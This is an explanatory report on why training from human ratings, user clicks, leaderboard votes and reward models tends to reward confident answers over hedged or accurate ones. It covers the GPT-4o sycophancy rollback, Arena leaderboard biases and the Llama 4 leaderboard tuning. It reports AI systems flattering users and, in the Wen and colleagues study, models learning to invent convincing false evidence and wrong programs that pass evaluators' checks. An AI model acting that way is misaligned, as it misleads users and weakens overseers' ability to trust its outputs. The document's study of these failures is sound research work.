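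The workers hired by Hosking and colleagues are the closest match to the people who rate answers for training. They were paid, had perfect approval records from earlier tasks, and saw two texts at a time. They also seem to have paid attention, since they scored misplaced texts below the texts paired with them more than 97% of the time. They still missed factual errors, especially when the text sounded sure. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, plenty of examples and knowledgeable raters would reduce the influence of first impressions but not remove it. The evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues mixed up their criteria even though these were explicit.

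Better models may make the raters' job harder. Nahar and colleagues used false answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request, and Hosking and colleagues collected texts from 2023 models. As models stop making the mistakes that an ordinary reader can catch, the remaining errors take expertise or time to find. A company would then have to keep improving its raters to keep q constant.

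## What votes, ratings and product tests record in deployed systems

Companies also use the product itself to learn what people like. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers shown side by side, and come back the next day or don't. These millions of signals come from people with real questions, but they rarely include a record of whether the answer was true.

User feedback can count against a model that admits ignorance, because users complain only about the errors they notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are false. Users notice 20 of the false answers and click thumbs-down on a tenth of those, which makes two complaints. The developer then trains the model to say "I don't know" in all 100 cases. Users can see each time that they got no answer, so if they complain at the same rate, the developer records ten complaints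 instead of two.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

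Adding a reward based on users' clicks can make a model more flattering even if the original reward is unchanged. Suppose the original reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the click reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the click reward has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still scores 0.4 points higher overall. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

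Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

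Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that engineers first narrowed many candidates down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people. After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users objected too. One had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

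The testers and the angry users may have been different kinds of people, or flattery may please people in a single answer but annoy them after a weekend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* supports the second explanation, since the company wrote there that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Even then, OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, because that version had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

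Sycophancy is different from hallucination, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the update's error rate on factual questions. But OpenAI wrote that it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a release. It promised to treat hallucination as a reason to block future releases, even when A/B tests look good.

### Whether users come back

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by the time of the April update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return, reasoning that people come back to a useful product.

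That argument has some force. A thumbs-up records only what the user thinks at that moment, but a user who later learns that an answer was wrong may stop coming back. Return rates could therefore reflect some errors that ratings miss. They still can't reflect errors that nobody discovers, and people also return out of habit or because they enjoy talking to the model. HH also did well on return rates.

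*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trained earlier versions of GPT-4o on users' choices. Low (2025) reposted it as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. According to the report, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they picked. People who worked on GPT-4o said that prerelease versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. The same approach did far better than expected on a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the answers they like.

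OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and gave topping the leaderboard as an example.

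When OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about its colder tone and some missed the old model, so Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. By the time OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). That share might have been larger if everyone had been able to choose the model for free.

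The Journal contrasts users' one-click feedback with evaluations by professionals, but OpenAI doesn't say in its two accounts of the April update how long such evaluators get for each task or whether they can decline subjects they don't know.

### How votes become a ranking

The leaderboard that Altman wanted to top is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as reward models do, but it scores each model rather than each answer. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

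LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group behind the leaderboard tried to separate a model's style from its other qualities. It added a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ·z)))

Here β is a model's strength, z holds the differences in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters give to each difference. The length term in z is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so twenty extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The calculation estimates β and γ together, so if longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, it attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model's strength.

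Length mattered most, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If two models are otherwise equal, an advantage of one unit on the rescaled measure of length raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, the top model kept its place, but Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

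Even with style control, votes don't measure accuracy. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that the method can't separate this effect from a preference for length. The method also doesn't correct for a short, plain answer that wins because voters missed its error.

In a later analysis, Arena added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers, which the sorting instructions described as calm, factual and objective, lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Some of this reflects what people asked for. For example, very negative answers beat neutral ones, probably because some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them.

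### Tuning a model for the leaderboard

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick (Willison, 2025). Meta released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of its contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The operators said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025).

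The public version ranked 32nd when the site added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and this tuning toward people's preferences produced a large gain. Arena's analysis of tone suggests that style accounted for part of the gain, since the experimental version fell in the ranking once the analysis took out emojis and sentiment. The published comparisons don't include error rates, so they don't show which version was more accurate, if either was.

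Companies can also gain by entering many versions and publishing the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 launch. To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

The researchers also found that raising the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test of Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organizers about unequal treatment. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, although readers can see for themselves why the better of two noisy scores will tend to be too high.

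Huang et al. (2026) show in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can change which model ranks first. They removed the most influential votes, so losing the same number at random would usually have much less effect. Still, when so few votes can change the result, ranking first is weak evidence that people prefer a model, let alone that it is more accurate.

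### Citations that do not support the claim

The people CNTI interviewed took links as a sign of accuracy and seldom opened them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in votes on chatbots that search the web, where answers with more citations tended to win. The study collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks, then added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as LMSYS had done.

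For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in voters' choices, and irrelevant citations had almost the same weight, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Voters who opened the links and cared about their contents should have given irrelevant citations much less credit than supporting ones. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to score answers higher for adding links, almost regardless of whether the links support the claims. However, the study is correlational, and answers with many links may also be more thorough in ways that voters like. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false.

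Miroyan and colleagues also found a sign that better information can win votes without visible links. On the ordinary leaderboard, they compared a Gemini model with and without web search, and turned off the citations. Neither version had a significant lead overall, but voters preferred the version with search on questions that asked for a fact. The researchers point to its precise dates, names and statistics. Some voters may have liked the precision without knowing whether the details were right, but searching makes the details more likely to be right.

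The votes have other limits. Not all visitors vote, and those who do may differ from the rest. Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a simple fact, so most votes were about analysis, recommendations and other tasks in which accuracy is one quality among several. Three experts judged a sample of 100 contests and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the disagreements as mistakes or the winning answer as the correct one, because only the person who typed a prompt knows exactly what she wanted.

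### Checking the winners' facts

Arena has since tried to measure accuracy, which its votes do not record. For a ranking launched in July 2026, it had AI agents check more than two million claims from its contests by searching the web. The agents judged 87% of claims true on the general leaderboard and 89% on the leaderboard for models with web search. General answers averaged five claims each and search answers nearly ten, which works out to about two false claims for every three general answers and about one for every search answer.

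Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity with voters and its truthfulness score. Over time, nearly every company's models had become more popular, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's had stayed at about the same level of factuality for a year. These results are better evidence than the Llama 4 episode that companies can win more votes without making their models more truthful, because they cover many models and measure truthfulness directly.

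The correlation doesn't show that voters ignore errors. It compares whole models, which differ in many other ways that people care about, and the checkers left out claims that could not be confirmed or refuted on the web. They also averaged over claims, so an answer with nine trivial true claims and one wrong drug dose would score 90%, even though a voter who noticed the wrong dose would be right to reject the answer.

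The new ranking weights factuality at 25% by default and votes at 75%. On factuality, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. An answer of "I don't know" therefore loses nothing on factuality, though it may still lose the vote. Arena launched the ranking as an option that visitors have to switch on, so the standard list still ranked models by preference.

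### Customers who can measure errors

Some customers can check accuracy directly. A programmer can run the code that a model writes. A company can test two models on a thousand old cases whose outcomes it already knows, then switch to the one that makes fewer costly mistakes. This gives developers a reason to improve accuracy even when raters don't notice errors.

Business customers appear to switch providers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses. By August, eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reported annualized revenue of more than $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI, and described Anthropic's Claude Code as a leading tool for developers.

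Neither report says that customers switched because of errors. Customers may have cared more about price, speed or how well the tools fitted their work. Arena's fact-check also found that the factuality of Anthropic's models stayed flat while that of OpenAI's improved, even though Anthropic was winning business. If buyers were rewarding correctness, they were probably rewarding code that works rather than true statements about history or medicine, and a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

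OpenAI evidently also thinks that factual accuracy sells. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, its September 2026 launch page for two models, has a section on factuality alongside those on coding and professional work. Advertising is only modest evidence of demand, but a company has little reason to promote something it thinks buyers don't care about.

Work done with AI also leaves evidence that a conversation does not, such as failed commands or corrections from users. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that uses such signals and doesn't rely on votes alone. These signals also need careful interpretation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a score that measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. In September, Arena changed the score to count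 every turn it could judge.

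## What audits find in preference data and reward models

Some developers have published their instructions to raters, the raters' choices, and the reward models trained on those choices, so researchers can check how much of users' demand for accuracy remains after each step. Audits have found a slight bias against hedged answers in the raters' choices and a much stronger one in the reward models.

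### Instructions to raters

OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT put helpfulness first when they labeled training data and truthfulness first only in the final evaluations. Anthropic left more to its raters' judgment. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but otherwise mostly let them decide what counted as helpful (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

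Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters often chose answers with dead web links. The researchers call these probably one of the simplest "lies" to debunk, since a rater only has to click. If raters miss even these, telling them to reward honesty is unlikely to help much with a wrong date or a made-up court case.

Anthropic picked raters whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that they would also be good judges of its responses. Early in the project, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's labelers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Readers can't tell from either figure who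 was right when people disagreed.

Bai and colleagues wrote that they had not focused on honesty because other techniques might teach it more efficiently than human feedback alone. Their larger models still improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the raters' choices evidently contained some information about truth.

Raters sometimes have to choose with little basis for a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings record judgments formed on the spot rather than preferences the raters already held. In two datasets, they found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Those were value judgments, and Ghafouri and colleagues think preferences are firmer when one answer is clearly better. But someone who isn't a doctor may find two confident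 accounts of a rare disease equally good and choose between them by tone.

Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference. This removes some choices that raters knew were guesses, but not the choices of raters who were persuaded by a confident tone.

### Hedges and boosters in the raters' choices

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for hedges and boosters. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with boosters.

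The raters were biased against expressions of doubt, but they did not favor boosters, which are phrases such as "I'm certain". Boosters appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, and raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with boosters.

This can be consistent with the strong correlation that Hosking and colleagues found between assertiveness and rated quality, because a sentence can sound assertive without a booster. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of a chatbot's answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on answers with boosters 89% of the time, on plain answers 86% of the time and on hedged answers about 10% of the time. Relying on an answer is not the same as preferring it, but the experiment shows that plain statements sounded almost as sure to people as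 statements with boosters, so readers can favor assertive answers without favoring boosters.

The bias in the datasets is small, and hedging may not be the cause of all of it. Zhou and colleagues counted words in existing answers, and the hedged answers may have been wrong more often. The three comparisons also don't fit on a single scale, because plain text beats hedges and boosters by the same margin, which should make those two tie, yet hedges lose to boosters. The texts in each comparison probably differed in other ways that mattered to raters. One of the four datasets is described as synthetic, so some of its choices may not have come from people.

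Hedges can be very useful to readers, as a game in the same study showed. Players won a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up instead. Half of the answers were wrong. When the chatbot used boosters only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but worded confidently. Those players made the right decision only 86% of the time in the rounds with reliable wording, most of which came later.

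Players found out after each round whether they had been right to rely on the chatbot. Raters usually get no such feedback, so they find a hedged answer less satisfying without benefiting from its warning.

### What reward models score

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. On questions about capital cities, plain statements scored an average of 4.03, statements with boosters 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements means odds of about 360 to 1 that a rater would choose the plain one.

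That is far more than the 9% difference in the raters' choices. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight bias. However, answers in a preference dataset usually differ in many ways, while in this test only the wording differed. A person choosing between "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" might well pick the first almost every time.

The order of the three scores may explain why language models use boosters that raters don't particularly like. Zhou and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Meta to answer questions and say how certain they were. The models used more hedges than boosters before RLHF and more boosters than hedges after it. The request discouraged plain answers, which had the highest score, and boosters had the next highest. Without such a request, only about 5% of answers contained any hedge or booster. The match is only suggestive, because OpenAI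 and Meta trained these models with their own reward models.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models. They took a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and made two copies of each answer, one ending with a confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the answer was the worse of the original pair. Since the copies were otherwise identical, differences in quality can't explain this preference. When the better answer had the low score and the worse one the high score, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

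Leng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with an ordinary reward model. Their figures for this model are mixed, although they write that such training worsened calibration. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers on six tests, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The gap shrank in nine of the 12 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 44 percentage points to 26, while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Both gaps are close to the share of wrong answers, which suggests that the model claimed almost complete confidence before and after training. Its calibration improved because it got more answers right without expressing more doubt.

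In another run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored the stated confidence directly. Calibration was worse than after ordinary training in nine of the 12 comparisons. This is better evidence that the reward model's bias affects the trained model, because the prompts let that bias influence training directly.

Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a public ranking, on questions with known answers. They compared the scores for plain answers with those for hedged answers, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a plain wrong one.

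The reward models did not rank answers in this order. When the correct answer contained the hedge and the wrong one didn't, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The smallest drop was 9.4 points and the largest was 30.6. The smallest came from the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, which had little accuracy to lose because it did no better than guessing on the mathematics questions. On multiple-choice mathematics, the top-ranked model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

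The hedge also usually lowered the score of a wrong answer, where it was most justified. On the same mathematics questions, the top-ranked model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. But on a test with especially plausible wrong answers, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

A plain correct answer still gets the highest score, so training on such scores encourages a language model to give one when it can. The training does harm when the model is unsure, because a best guess stated plainly tends to score higher than the same guess with a warning, whether or not the guess is right.

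Fixing one bias can also create another. Fein and colleagues found that the older OpenAssistant model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized them. For the Allen Institute's model, rewriting the correct answer to be wordier cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 81% to 56%. The user's opinion could also change the scores of all five reward models. On questions they had otherwise scored correctly, they favored a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when the user suggested it.

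Abstention may fare even worse than hedging. Anthropic's 2022 reward model picked the better answer in 86% of test comparisons that the company's researchers wrote. It was confidently wrong on three, all of which paired an admission of ignorance with a polished but misleading answer. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One answer was "I don't know", with a suggestion to try Google. The model preferred the other, which explained the Electoral College but gave the wrong numbers for total electors and votes needed to win.

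The researchers judged "I don't know" to be the better answer, but many users would probably disagree, since most of the flawed explanation was right. Bai and colleagues also point out that people wrote the misleading answer, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models. Three cases are too few to show how reward models treat abstention in general, but they fit Hosking and colleagues' finding that refusals lower ratings more than factual errors do.

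### How training amplifies a small difference

A slight penalty on hedges can have a large effect, as the earlier example of the viral infection showed. The reason lies in the penalty on a model's drift from its starting point, which developers measure with a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In theory, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When one probability is divided by another, the rescaling cancels out:

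new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

In the viral infection example, the unhedged answer scored 0.41 higher, so with β at 0.1 its odds grow by a factor of exp(4.1), or about 60. A model that started out hedging 90% of the time would end up writing the unhedged answer about 87% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues found a smaller bias in preference data. If "9% less often" means that plain text wins 54.5% of comparisons and hedged text 45.5%, the gap in scores is 0.18. With the same β, the odds of plain text grow about sixfold, so a model that had hedged half the time would hedge about 14% of the time.

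The formula describes the end point of perfect optimization, but developers usually stop training before reaching it. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times as much drift.

Developers also have good reason to stop training early, because reward model scores become unreliable as the language model's answers move away from those that raters saw. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model on the scores from one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores.

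The formula also treats each answer separately, but a real model uses the same parameters to answer questions on every subject. Training that discourages hedges in medical answers may therefore discourage them in legal answers too, or rewards for other qualities may have the opposite effect. Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes, so RLHF had not removed hedging from that model. A clear instruction could also still make the RLHF models cautious. When told to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, they tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and they were better at this than GPT-3.

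### Training on what evaluators approve

Preference training may also make errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

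The researchers used two rewards for the reading task, one from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

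Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per answer on the reading task and ten on the programming task, and Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgments. Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved, but barely changed the share that were correct. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

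| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. This doesn't seem to be due to carelessness, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. They also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

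Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence, or wrote arguments that began by supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Its wrong programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. One of them passed all the tests an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The version from before training had passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

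The earlier calculation held q, the share of raters who notice an error, fixed during training. The experiment suggests that training can lower q. A model earns more reward both when it makes fewer errors and when raters notice fewer of them, and the training calculation does not distinguish between the two.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only. Correctness improved, and the number of wrong answers that evaluators approved increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model had no incentive to explain its answers well, so its arguments were often unconvincing and evaluators marked themselves unsure. A developer choosing between models by approval alone could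 therefore reject the more accurate one.

Evaluators had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With more time or better tools, they would probably have caught more errors. But Wen and colleagues note that people who give feedback on chatbots often spend only a minute or so on an answer, and many are untrained. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward only imitated human judgment.

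### Making a model warmer

Changing a model's tone may reduce its accuracy even if no rater rewards a false answer. An Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The instructions were to write with empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, keep additions short, and preserve "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content". The models became less reliable and more sycophantic.

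If the rewriting followed these instructions, false statements in the new examples can't explain the result. The model may have learned a broader lesson from the change in tone, for instance that a caring friend doesn't contradict people. A developer who made GPT-5 warmer to please the users who complained about its colder manner could introduce errors they didn't ask for.

Besides a friendly style, the instructions called for the rewriter to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, which is close to agreeing with the user. Some of the sycophancy may come from that instruction rather than from warmth itself. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a second model on equally warm answers that correct the user's mistakes.

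## Why next-word training produces confident errors, in theory

A language model already makes things up before raters and reward models are used to train it. Theorists have therefore asked whether the base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. They have proved that, for some kinds of facts, a model that fits such text well must produce falsehoods.

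### What the loss rewards

The cross-entropy loss has no term for truth, and an admission of ignorance can cost a model more than a guess.

Suppose the model reads an obituary up to "was born on" and has no information about the person. If the date is one token, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of ln(365), or about 5.9. If it put 99% of its probability on an admission of ignorance and spread the other 1% evenly over the dates, the loss would be about 10.5. People who write obituaries know the date, so an admission of ignorance almost never appears at this point, and training makes the model less likely to produce one.

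When the same model writes an obituary, it picks one of the dates and is wrong 364 times in 365. The sentence sounds confident because the model is imitating confident sentences, even though it gave that date a probability of only 0.3%.

Good prediction and truthful writing are therefore different goals. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about named people's lunches will produce mostly falsehoods.

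The theory in OpenAI's preprint of September 2025 applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text. A model that writes one word at a time can start a sentence that it has no true way to finish, but according to the preprint, this is not the basic cause of confident errors. The probability of a whole document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so modelling whole documents is mathematically equivalent to predicting each next token.

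A language model could avoid all errors by reproducing the true distribution of error-free text exactly, but learning that distribution would take an impossible amount of data. It could also avoid them by always answering "I don't know", but its loss would be very high. The theorists therefore had to show that a model between these extremes, with a low loss and a finite amount of training text, makes errors.

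### From writing statements to judging them

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues compare the task of writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The second task is binary classification, which learning theorists have studied for decades, and they know a good deal about when it must fail.

The classification test contains valid statements and errors in equal parts. The valid ones appear as often as they do in the training text, and the errors are a random draw from all the plausible errors, each equally likely. A language model can take this test without any further training. If there are |E| plausible errors, count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any language model and any error-free training text,

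error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of poor calibration. When the model answers prompts, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and |E| the smallest number of errors.

In the proof, the classifier can fail the test in two ways. One is to accept a false statement, which means the model gives that statement a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

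The classifier rejects a true statement when the model gives it a probability below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. About 30% of a calibrated model's output also consists of statements below the threshold. False statements vastly outnumber true ones below the threshold, so nearly all of that 30% is error. The error rate is again about twice the misclassification rate. The term |V|/|E| allows for the few true statements in that 30%.

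The unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the correct date, which makes up half of the test. It therefore misclassifies 50% of the test, and doubling that gives 100%. The first correction is 2/364, or about 0.5%, because both the correct date and "I don't know" count as valid. The other correction, δ, is zero. The bound therefore puts the error rate at about 99.5% or more, and the true rate is 99.7%.

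### Why training keeps δ small

δ compares two shares. One is the share of the model's own output that consists of statements above the threshold, and the other is the share of the training text that does. If the model puts 80% of its probability on such statements but they make up only 70% of the text, δ is 0.1.

That model could easily lower its loss by shrinking all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor and enlarging the rest to compensate, until the 80% became 70%. This would reduce the loss by about 0.03. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss with respect to such a rescaling, so as long as δ is not zero, training can still lower the loss. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which seems likely for a network with billions of parameters.

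A small δ is a weak requirement, since a useless model that gives every possible statement the same probability also has a δ of zero. Similarly, a weather forecaster's average forecast can match the average frequency of rain even if she can't tell which days will be wet. There is some evidence that base models meet stricter requirements too. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions matched how often those answers were right. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theory needs a different kind of calibration, which concerns statements that the model writes freely.

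### Birthdays and the singleton rate

The bound is useful only with an estimate of how often the classifier must fail. An old statistical result gives such an estimate for facts that follow no pattern.

Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her collection. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught is about 20%. This is because if any one of the 100 is treated as the next catch, it is new compared with the other 99 exactly when it is the only one of its species, which is true of 20 in 100. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It works for any distribution of species, as long as each catch is an independent draw.

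For language models, Kalai and colleagues replace butterflies with questions that the training text answers. The *singleton rate* is the number of questions the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. It estimates the share of new questions that the text never answers.

The model has nothing to go on for those questions. The proof makes this precise by supposing that nature picks the right answers to them only after training has finished. This changes nothing, since the training text contained no information about them, but it makes clear that the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. It misclassifies half of such cases, and the factor of two in the bound turns that half into all of them. For facts of this kind, with at least 99% probability,

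error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples.

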